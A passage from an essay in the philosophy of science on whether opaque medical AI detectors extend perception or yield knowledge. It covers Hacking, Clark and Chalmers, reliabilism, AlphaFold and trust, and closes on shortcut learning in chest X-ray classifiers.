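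REDMOD meets the causal requirement, because its score depends on how X-rays passed through the patient's pancreas. Its use of computation doesn't disqualify it, as the pilot example shows. But the score has no parts that correspond to parts of the pancreas, so it is not a map. Even by Hacking's standard, then, a doctor does not see early cancer with REDMOD. A wavelet-filtered scan would come closer to meeting that standard, since it is still laid out like the organ.

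### A verdict with nothing to explore

A person looking through a telescope can refocus it, move it, and notice something she wasn't looking for. A doctor can't explore a detector's flag this way, because it is only a yes or no, whereas one slice of a CT scan commonly has 512 × 512 pixels. However closely she looks at the flag, it won't reveal a second illness or a fault in the scanner.

Users of sensory substitution, by contrast, do learn to perceive through a device. In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a system that connected a television camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points pressed against a blind person's back. At first the users felt only patterns on their skin. With practice they began to recognise objects and to experience the objects as being in front of them. Moving the camera themselves seems to have been essential. When a user turned the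 camera, the pattern shifted in a regular way, so she could learn which changes came from her own movements and which came from the world. According to Toon, the philosopher Andy Clark counts this kind of device as part of a user's perceptual system.

A doctor could try something similar with a detector by blurring or covering part of a scan, running the detector again and watching how the score changes. After some months, she might develop a feel for what raises the score. Whether that would ever amount to perceiving is an open question, but it would at least be the right kind of activity, unlike reading one score per patient.

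A defender of the argument might point out that people have learned a great deal from instruments that give only a reading, such as thermometers and Geiger counters. These examples support the weaker conclusion that such instruments extend what people can detect, and detectors do seem to do this. That conclusion is enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't support the comparison with glasses that made the original argument attractive. Someone who relies on a reading has to ask how often such readings are wrong.

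### Trusting an instrument before anyone can explain it

Another objection is that optics explains why a telescope's image resembles the thing it points at, whereas nothing comparable explains why a learned combination of textures is associated with cancer. The usual reply is that Galileo announced the moons of Jupiter in 1610, a year before Johannes Kepler published an account of how the telescope's lenses form an image. If astronomers could reasonably believe in the moons before they had the theory, doctors might reasonably believe a well-tested detector.

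Hacking's history of the microscope supports this reply better. He thinks nobody understood how microscopes work until 1873, when the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine structures. Biologists before Abbe had a mistaken theory but were still right about much of what they saw. Similarly, scientists first took the field emission microscope's pictures of ring-shaped molecules to be something like shadows, and they kept trusting the pictures after learning that they came from diffraction.

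But microscopists also made plenty of mistakes. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often considered the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and Hacking thinks this was perfectly sensible because the lenses of the time distorted things so badly. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules were part of living material. The globules turned out to be artifacts of the instrument. So people can learn to use an instrument well without a theory of how it works, but they need some other way to tell good images from bad ones.

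A lens also differs from a learned mapping in that it bends starlight by the same laws as light from a church tower, so we can learn something about how a telescope will perform on stars by testing it on towers. In 1610 this was still an assumption. Hacking notes that Galileo took the laws of vision to be the same in the heavens as on earth, and later physics confirmed this.

A detector's weights come from fitting a particular collection of scans, and no law of nature ensures that they will work equally well on scans from a new machine or a different group of patients. Doctors can reasonably trust a detector in the kinds of cases where people have tested it, even without a theory of why it works. A theory of optics gives people grounds to trust a telescope even where nobody has tested it.

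### Whether a detector can outrun its labels

Because people supply a detector's labels, the detector may seem able only to repeat what people already know. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* takes a related view of language models, arguing that they extend structures already present in human language and lack the experience of the world that corrects people's beliefs.

If every radiologist mistakes a certain harmless shadow for a nodule, a detector trained on their readings will learn to make the same mistake. But it could still be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose three radiologists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, and a detector that learned to match the majority would be right just as often.

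The objection fails for REDMOD because its labels came from what later happened to the patients, not from anyone's reading of the scans. It could therefore learn a difference that no one had noticed. But people still chose which question to ask, and REDMOD can't detect a disease it had no labels for.

### The extended mind

A detector that does not extend perception might still extend thought. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen replaces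 one that the brain would otherwise have to perform.

Clark and Chalmers generalise from this. They argue that a process outside someone's head is part of her thinking if we would count it as part of her thinking without hesitation if it happened inside her head. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

Toon uses the parity principle to argue that microscopes extend perception. He imagines a Martian with the equivalent of a microscope built into its head. People would readily say that this Martian perceives cells. A scientist at a microscope differs only in that part of the mechanism lies outside her skull, so she must perceive cells too. Unlike Hacking's argument from coincidence, this argument does not depend on an inference to the best explanation.

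The same thought experiment gives less support to the idea that REDMOD extends perception. Imagine a Martian who looks at a CT scan, sees a normal pancreas and gets a sudden feeling that the patient has cancer. The feeling is right as often as REDMOD is. Most people would probably call this a hunch. Humans may have similar hunches. If DiGirolamo and his colleagues are right about the missed lung nodules, the detection took place inside the radiologists' heads, but it would still be strange to say that the radiologists saw those nodules. So REDMOD's processing would not count as seeing even if it happened inside somebody's head, and the parity principle therefore gives no reason to count it as seeing when it happens outside.

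REDMOD's processing could still be an unconscious part of a doctor's thinking. Clark and Chalmers point out that memory, language and skill all involve unconscious processes. It also doesn't matter much that REDMOD works so differently from a brain. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* stresses that the inner and outer parts of an extended process can be very different in kind and still closely integrated.

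Clark has applied these ideas to recent AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information counts as part of a person's extended mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and he expects people to get used to this as they adopt more personalised AI. Whether an AI's output counts therefore depends largely on what "properly integrated" means.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask a similar question about a machine. They built Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions using a database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications. Software converts the user's question into a list of 1,536 numbers, finds the passages whose lists are closest to it, and adds them to the model's prompt. Smart and his co-authors conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, even though its ability to answer as it does depends on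 the database. This suggests that a doctor's reliance on REDMOD to catch more cancers would not by itself make REDMOD part of her mind.

### Otto's notebook and the radiologist's detector

Clark and Chalmers's other main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. They argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

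Gertler, a philosopher of mind, distinguishes this from the claim that outside devices can do some of a person's processing, as a calculator might if the person always carried it. A detector is more like the calculator, since it works out something new. But the conditions Clark and Chalmers draw from Otto's case are a useful test of how closely a radiologist and a detector are joined.

- Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook where it is relevant. A radiologist could meet this condition if her hospital runs the detector on every abdominal scan, but not if she opens it only for puzzling cases.
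- The information in the notebook is easy to get at. A flag that appears beside the scan is equally easy to get at. Systems do fail, but Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional interruptions, since sleep and drink interrupt the brain as well. Clark does worry about the dependence involved. New Scientist reports his concern that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services are ever unavailable.
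- Otto automatically endorses what he reads in the notebook. A radiologist who did this with a detector's flags would be making a mistake.
- Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. A radiologist can't have endorsed a verdict on a scan that nobody had read before. At most, she has endorsed the detector after looking at its test results. Clark and Chalmers are themselves unsure whether belief requires this condition.

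A detector in routine use could satisfy the conditions of constant use and easy access. It fails the condition of past endorsement, though that may not matter. The difficult condition is automatic endorsement.

### Why automatic endorsement conflicts with the advice to check

Where one person in 100 has pancreatic cancer, a radiologist who automatically believed each REDMOD flag would be wrong about 26 times out of 27, so she should do other tests before believing one. But the more carefully she checks, the more the detector resembles a colleague whose opinion she weighs rather than Otto's notebook. Under Clark and Chalmers's condition, the detector could be part of her mind only if she believed its flags automatically, without those tests.

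Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook gives the wrong street for the museum, and they say that the twin himself has a false belief. If a detector were part of a radiologist's mind, as the notebook is part of the twin's, believing a false alarm would be her own error from the start rather than a case of accepting bad advice. This affects whether she and the detector could count as one accountable agent.

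Toon suggests that extended perception may not require automatic endorsement. His Martian might sometimes doubt its microscope eye and still perceive cells with it. He admits that dropping such conditions could make far too many things count as extended perception. His suggestion is plausible for microscopes, because a scientist who doubts the image still sees it, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. It is less plausible for a detector that gives only a verdict, because a doctor who disbelieves the flag sees the same normal-looking pancreas as before.

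Alternatively, the radiologist could automatically accept a weaker claim than the detector's verdict. She could take a flag to mean only that about one in 27 patients like this one has cancer, and then decide what to do. This is compatible with checking and is probably the best way to use such a detector, but it works only if she knows the error rates for patients like hers. She would also be accepting a statistic about a group of patients, which is very different from perceiving a tumour.

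One reason to hold detectors to a higher standard than eyes is that their mistakes may be harder to recognise. Eyes also make mistakes, but people have learned the signs that their eyes may be misleading them, so they can trust them by default and become more careful in fog, at a distance or after a few drinks. A radiologist could treat a detector the same way if its mistakes came with signs she could recognise. But when she can't see the pattern behind a flag, a false alarm may look exactly like a correct one.

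## Whether a verdict nobody can check can count as knowledge

Suppose REDMOD flags a scan, the doctor believes the flag, and the patient does have pancreatic cancer. The doctor is right, but it is less clear that she knows the patient has cancer, because a false alarm would have looked exactly the same to her. The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. To know something, a person needs reasons for it that she can assess.
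2. The user of an opaque detector, whose workings she cannot follow, has no reason to believe its verdict beyond the fact that the detector returned it.
3. So she does not know that the verdict is true.

It is attractive to say that knowledge requires reasons, because people can be right by luck. A gambler who guesses the winning horse doesn't know which horse will win, seemingly because she has no reason for her guess. *Critical Engagement* makes a related case for transparency in medical AI, arguing that doctors who can see a model's reasons can question them as they would a colleague's, change their minds and gain knowledge. This is a good argument for wanting transparency, but it doesn't show that a doctor without it knows nothing.

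Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, reach the sceptical conclusion with a different argument. They describe a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. On their view, a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false, a condition that philosophers call safety. The doctor has evidence that the system is generally reliable. But systems sometimes malfunction, and he can't check this particular prediction, so from his perspective the belief could easily be false.

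This argument may rule out too much. A doctor who reads a potassium level off a laboratory report can't check it by eye either, yet most people would say she knows the patient's potassium level. She can rely on the report partly because technicians regularly test the analyser on samples of known concentration. A hospital could likewise test a detector on scans whose outcomes it already knows. This would catch a detector that had broken down, but not one that was working as designed and was wrong about an unusual patient.

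### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilists reject the demand for reasons. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to explain why.

Reliabilism fits many ordinary cases. A three-year-old who sees a dog in the garden knows it's there, but she has no views about whether eyesight is reliable and couldn't defend relying on it. If knowledge required such a defence, small children would know almost nothing. A reliabilist can treat the doctor in the same way. If believing a detector's verdicts reliably leads her to the truth, her beliefs are justified, whatever she can or can't see in the scan.

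### Norman, Truetemp and the chick sexers

The best-known counterexample to simple reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. He is right, but he has no other evidence. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified. BonJour thinks it is irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it is true by accident.

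Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), is closer to the doctor's situation because his beliefs come from a machine. A surgeon has implanted a tiny thermometer and computer in his head without his knowledge. He often finds himself thinking, correctly, that the temperature is some exact number of degrees. He does not know why he has these thoughts and has never checked one against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature.

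Goldman replied to BonJour that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed some sign of it. Reliabilists can therefore say that a belief loses its justification if the believer ignores good grounds for doubting its source. The same standard seems right for detectors. A doctor who found an unlabelled program on a hospital computer and believed all its verdicts would be acting badly, even if the program happened to be excellent.

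The case of chick sexers prompts the opposite intuition. Trained sorters at hatcheries separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, very quickly and with few mistakes. As philosophers usually tell the story, the sorters can't say what they are responding to. In some versions, they think they are going by sight when they are going by smell. Most people would still say that a sorter knows which chicks are female.

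Philosophers' version of chick sexing exaggerates how mysterious the skill is. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, showed novices 18 photographs of chicks' genitals, then told some of them where to look and what shape to look for. Those novices improved from slightly better than chance to about the level of experts. So people can describe at least part of the pattern, and a beginner can learn it quickly from the description.

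Even in the exaggerated version, the sorter, unlike Norman and Truetemp, has excellent evidence that she is right, though she can't say what the pattern is. She learned the job from people who corrected her mistakes, and the chicks grow up, so the hatchery soon finds out if she is bad at it.

### What a track record adds

Suppose Norman records each of his clairvoyant hunches about where the President is in a diary and compares it with the next day's newspaper. After 200 hunches, he has been right 190 times. His next hunch feels just like the first one, and he still has no idea how clairvoyance works, but he now has a reason to believe the hunch that he can assess.

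A doctor who has read a good study of a detector is like Norman with the diary. She can answer the sceptical argument without being a reliabilist by accepting that knowledge requires reasons and pointing out that, besides the detector's output, she has evidence of how often such outputs are right. BonJour's objection doesn't apply to her belief, because he objected to beliefs that the believer has no reason to think reliable.

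But 190 correct hunches out of 200 would be less impressive if the President spent 94% of his time in Washington, since Norman could have been right about 188 times by always guessing Washington. The same problem arises with rare diseases. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 had pancreatic cancer, REDMOD's published error rates imply that it would leave about 8,056 people unflagged, about 8,029 of them cancer-free. A doctor who believed each negative result would be right 99.7% of the time. If she ignored the scans and assumed everyone was cancer-free, she would still be right 99% of the time.

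At that rate of disease, however, only about one positive result in 27 would be correct. A doctor who concluded from a positive result that the patient had cancer would be using a very unreliable process, so even a reliabilist should deny that she knew it when she was right. She could still know that the patient's risk had risen from 1% to nearly 4%. As a screening tool, REDMOD is unlike the detector assumed in much of the philosophical discussion, whose verdicts are nearly always true. The doctor's ignorance has little to do with opacity, since a transparent test with the same error rates would leave her no better off.

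Some philosophers think a track record is a poor reason to accept a verdict. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) argues that inferring reliability from past performance, which it calls "brute inductivism" after the philosopher Eamon Duede, reduces the theory of scientific knowledge to accounting. The objection is fair if the aim is to understand a disease, because a list of successes doesn't explain any of them, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to diagnose it. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to believe that it relieved pain.

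Norman's power works only under certain conditions, and he can't tell from his diary what they are. If they stop holding, his hunches will feel the same as before, and he will learn of the change only when his predictions start to fail.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains that they shift attention from the opaque process to the procedures people use to test it, which are not opaque. Those procedures must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence, and REDMOD has some of each.

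| Source of reliability | What it involves | What REDMOD has |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the software computes what its designers intended, and that its results match the world | A test on 493 held-out scans; tests elsewhere only on people without cancer |
| Robustness analysis | Checking that results survive changes that shouldn't matter | The same result for 90 to 92% of patients on an earlier scan |
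| A history of successful and unsuccessful use | Seeing how the same methods have done before | Well-established statistical methods, but no results yet from the planned prospective study |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the design and the results | A plausible but untested account of why the textures go with cancer |

This is a more useful standard than a single accuracy figure, because a detector can do well on one row and badly on another. It also shows how a doctor might become more justified in relying on REDMOD without learning more about how it works. Results from the prospective study would improve both the first and third rows.

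Expert judgement is the least informative of the four sources for a detector valued for finding what experts can't. Radiologists can say whether the software has outlined the right organ, but they have little basis for saying whether a texture score is too high. Robustness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a detector can make the same error consistently.

### Reliable over which patients, scanners and years

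Every version of reliabilism has to specify which process must be reliable. When a doctor accepts a detector's verdict about a 45-year-old woman scanned on a new machine, the doctor is trusting a detector, this particular detector, this detector on women under 50, and this detector on scans from that machine. All four descriptions are correct, but the processes they describe may differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among such descriptions.

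For detectors the problem is practical. Suppose a hospital tests one on 1,000 scans, 900 from an old scanner and 100 from a new one. The detector is right about 95% of the old scanner's images and 60% of the new one's, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A doctor who has read only the overall figure might rely on the detector for a patient scanned on the new machine, where it is wrong about 40% of the time.

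The doctor cannot always use the narrowest description that fits her patient. At the limit, that description fits only one scan, and the detector is either right or wrong about it. Even much broader descriptions leave far too few cancers to estimate a sensitivity. REDMOD's test set contained 63 cancers, so dividing them by three types of scanner, two sexes and three age groups would leave an average of 3.5 in each of the 18 groups.

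A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough cases, and to divide it further only where there is reason to expect a difference. Scanner type is worth separating because it changes the texture of the image, while the day of the week probably isn't. But this compromise relies on knowing what the detector responds to. If nobody knows that, nobody can be sure which differences between patients matter. Even the day of the week might matter if the hospital scans its sickest patients on Mondays. Opacity therefore somewhat weakens even a purely reliabilist case for a detector, because it makes it harder to tell which cases the detector is reliable for.

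Hospitals replace scanners and change their procedures, so a test from 2026 describes the process only as it was then. A doctor who relies on that test in 2030 is assuming that nothing relevant has changed.

### Pigeons and what accuracy can justify

Ramón Alvarado, who worked with Humphreys on opacity, argues in *Should We Replace Radiologists with Deep Learning?* (2022) that accuracy isn't enough. He points out that pigeons have learned to pick out cancer in images of breast tissue, and that the pooled answers of several birds are very accurate. If accuracy alone were a good reason to replace radiologists with a detector, it would also be a good reason to replace them with a flock of pigeons, which few people would accept. Alvarado thinks that trusting a medical system also requires some understanding of how its errors arise and what to do about them.

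People might have other reasons for rejecting the pigeons. Birds get tired and die, and nobody can copy a trained one and send it to another hospital. A fixed detector has none of these problems. People might also accept pigeons in some roles. APOPO, a charity working in Tanzania and elsewhere, has trained rats to find tuberculosis by sniffing sputum samples. Laboratory staff then test the samples the rats pick out, which is a sensible arrangement even if nobody knows what the rats smell.

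The rat results suggest a narrower conclusion than Alvarado's. Good accuracy can justify using a detector to decide whom to examine more closely, even if nobody understands its errors. It does much less to justify acting on the verdict with no further test, because no later step would catch a mistake before it affected the patient. The pigeon results also support his concern about errors. The same birds that did well on tissue slides only memorised the answers when judging suspicious masses on mammograms, and they failed on new examples, which nobody would have predicted from their slide scores alone.

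### The AlphaFold trilemma

The doctor can at least hope for a biopsy, but biologists who use AlphaFold often rely on predictions that nobody plans to test. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2020, experimenters had determined about 170,000 protein structures with slow, expensive methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million.

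Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether science knows these structures. She sets out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows, in an appropriate way, from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that no human being knows it or has any way of getting at it.

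If AlphaFold's untested predictions are scientific knowledge, the second claim requires that they follow from a principle that is also scientific knowledge. But nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which to derive them. If AlphaFold contains one, nobody can extract it, so it would be strongly opaque scientific knowledge, which the third claim rules out.

Zakharova defends the second claim by comparing AlphaFold with cases where a theory is available. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. Knowing that a source is usually right doesn't seem to be enough. Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that hers will lose. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and thinks it would be absurd to count his predictions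 as scientific knowledge.

Her solution is to reject the third claim. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution and that no individual scientist needs to have it in mind. A reviewed textbook in a library can contain such knowledge while nobody is thinking about its contents. Bird requires that the knowledge take the form of claims, that mechanisms make those claims likely to be true, and that the claims feed into further research or action. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that AlphaFold meets all three conditions. Its predictions are claims about structures, researchers publish peer-reviewed assessments of them, and drug developers build on them. Zakharova knows that she is going further than the library example, since somebody could always read the textbook.

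The predictions seem to meet Bird's conditions, but it is less clear that the hidden principle does. Nobody has managed to state it as a claim. Reviewers have checked the predicted shapes but not the principle, and drug developers use only the shapes. Zakharova replies that the principle drives research indirectly, through the predictions, but by that standard many other things inside a laboratory's computers would count as scientific knowledge. She also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. It might instead use shortcuts, patterns that predict the right shape for reasons unrelated to how proteins fold in nature.

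Weakening the second claim would be simpler. Zakharova considers counting predictions as knowledge if they are produced from enough data by methods that filter out errors well. She objects that this would show only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she has already granted. But knowledge of a particular structure may require nothing more than reliability.

The lottery example doesn't show otherwise. The holder of the winning ticket has exactly the same evidence that she will lose as everyone else, because the odds are the same for every ticket. AlphaFold's prediction depends on the sequence of the particular protein, and the system gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so users can see where it is more likely to be wrong. Relying on it is much closer to reading a thermometer than to reasoning from odds. The guru example is harder to dismiss, but if hundreds of his predictions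 had come true under fair conditions, refusing to believe the next one would start to look stubborn.

Zakharova doubts that computational reliabilism can cover AlphaFold, because nobody can validate a prediction about a structure that nobody has determined. That is true of each such prediction when it appears, but people can still test the method. In the CASP contests, organisers ask competitors to predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's success there is good evidence about proteins like those in the contest. Whether that evidence extends to all 200 million predictions depends on how similar the proteins are to those in the contest, which is the generality problem again.

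Zakharova's case for her first claim depends partly on scientists taking the predicted structures at face value, but they may not always do so. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog that describes research by Hill and Stein, reports that scientists also use the predictions as starting estimates when they determine a structure by experiment. Before, they generally started from the structure of a different protein, which is usually further from the final result than a prediction is. Scientists who work this way treat the prediction as a good guess that still needs testing. Structural biologists determine structures for a living, so they may be harder to satisfy than the chemists who use the results, but their practice still weakens the argument that scientists already treat the predictions as knowledge.

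### Deferring to a detector as one defers to an expert

Bird's view makes the individual's lack of reasons look less alarming, and it builds on the familiar fact that most scientists depend on work they could not check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it. He thought that either only the group knows the result, or individual members know it even though trust in their colleagues replaces much of their own evidence. On either view, requiring each knower to assess the reasons for herself is too strong.

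If a physicist can know something on the word of 98 colleagues, perhaps a doctor can know something from a detector's output. But the physicist has reasons to trust her colleagues that don't apply to a detector. They have training and reputations, they can explain what they did, and they will be in trouble if they made it up. Duede accepts in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, but argues that their basis for doing so is philosophically new.

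Koskinen thinks the difference is serious enough that no existing account of trust in science fits AI. Her argument has three main premises:

- When scientists depend on work that they cannot check, they need to trust someone who can take responsibility for it. Mere reliance isn't enough. A colleague who fakes data betrays that trust, while a rope that snaps has only disappointed the climber.
- To take full responsibility for an instrument, a person has to understand how it works. Scientists can use a telescope they don't understand because they trust the people who built it, and those people do understand it.
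- Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, including its developers.

So scientists who rely on such a system have nobody to trust in the way that science requires. Koskinen doesn't deny that the system may be reliable. She objects that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well but leave out responsibility altogether. She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form a single extended agent. One obstacle is Clark and Chalmers's condition that the agent endorse the information automatically, which scientists who keep testing their models clearly don't meet. She accepts that opaque systems are harmless as a source of hypotheses if scientists justify the hypotheses in some other way.

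Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects Koskinen's premise that responsibility requires full understanding. Parents are responsible for what their three-year-old does, though they often don't know why he did it and his brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, and nobody concludes that they aren't responsible for their results. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He adds that Koskinen's premise would let companies disclaim responsibility for any product too complicated to understand.

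The example of the child is weak because Koskinen's question is about vouching, and a father may have to pay for a window his son broke without vouching for the boy's account of how it happened. Peters's comparison with researchers is better, and Koskinen anticipates it. She argues that scientists don't accept a claim because of what went on in a researcher's head. They ask for a public justification that others can examine, and an opaque system may not be able to supply one. Peters answers that researchers' explanations are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can produce similar explanations for an AI system's outputs. Later in 2024, Koskinen rejected both of Peters's main points, and Peters defended them in *Living with Uncertainty*.

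Peters seems to concede too much about explanations. If a researcher's stated reasons are a rationalisation, her claim can still be justified, because other people can check whether those reasons support it. An invented explanation of why REDMOD flagged a scan gives them much less to check. A better public justification for the flag is the record of what happened to other patients with similar scores. That record is only statistical, but anyone can examine it.

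Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects Koskinen's premise about trust. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it, as long as trustworthy researchers have convincingly established by experiment or observation that it is reliable in the given context. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, the 2021 version of AlphaFold. On his view, scientists still have to trust those researchers to have tested the system properly, but the researchers can do that without knowing what the system has learned.

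This seems right about the verdict, and it fits how medicine already works. A doctor who relies on REDMOD trusts Mukherjee and colleagues to have labelled the scans honestly, kept the test set separate and reported the failures. The researchers can answer for all of that. They can also answer for a value judgement that Koskinen would worry about, which is how much weight they gave a missed cancer and a false alarm when they set the threshold.

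Koskinen's argument still has some force in conditions where the detector hasn't been tested. Nobody can predict how REDMOD will perform on a new scanner as confidently as an engineer who understands a bridge can predict whether it will bear an untested load. A hospital that installs a new scanner can't settle the question by asking the developers. If it keeps using the detector without retesting it, the hospital takes on a responsibility that neither the developers nor the original testers can fulfil for it.

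## How a detector can be accurate for the wrong reason

A detector that responds to the disease can stop doing so when used with a new scanner. Other detectors pass their tests without ever responding to the disease. They rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data for a reason unrelated to what people want to detect. Shortcuts often come from confounding, where a third factor, such as the hospital that took the scan, is associated with both the pattern and the disease.

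### A detector that only recognises the hospital

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats very sick patients, and 80% of its scans come from people with the disease, compared with only 5% at Hospital B. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different textures in the images. A network trained on the pooled scans can greatly reduce its average error by learning to tell the scanners apart, which may be much easier than learning what the disease looks like.

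A detector that learned nothing else would flag every scan from Hospital A and none from Hospital B.

| | People with the disease | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (all flagged) | 800 | 200 |
| Hospital B (none flagged) | 50 | 950 |

It would catch 800 of the 850 sick people (94% sensitivity) and leave 950 of the 1,150 healthy people unflagged (83% specificity). Both figures are higher than REDMOD's.

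A held-out test would not expose this detector. If the researchers set aside 400 scans at random, about 200 will come from each hospital, including about 160 from sick people at Hospital A and 10 from sick people at Hospital B. The detector will catch about 160 of the 170 sick people and leave about 190 of the 230 healthy people unflagged, the same 94% and 83% as before. A bigger test set would only make these figures more precise. Held-out tests can catch a detector that has memorised quirks of individual scans, but this one relies on the texture of Hospital A's scanner, which is in every scan from that hospital, including those held out for testing.

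The detector is useless even at the hospitals that supplied the scans. A patient at Hospital A has an 80% chance of being ill before the scan, and still has an 80% chance after the detector flags it. At a third hospital with a different scanner, the detector might flag everyone, nobody, or a mixture unrelated to illness. Its AUROC there would be about 0.5, compared with 0.88 on the pooled scans. The researchers would also get 0.5 if they tested the detector on Hospital A and Hospital B separately, but they would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered.

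### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

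When scored on one hospital at a time, the same network had an AUROC of just 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its 0.931 on the combined data therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861.

The network had still learned something about pneumonia. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The held-out test was a misleading measure of how much the network had learned.

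To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on held-out X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
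| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Someone choosing among these five networks by held-out score, the usual test, would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The network with the worst held-out score did best there.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but it didn't need them. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

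Training on images from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Many early COVID-19 detectors had a similar weakness. Their developers took X-rays of COVID patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so almost anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that networks trained this way relied on such differences, including lettering on the images, and did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

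### Predicting beer drinking and race

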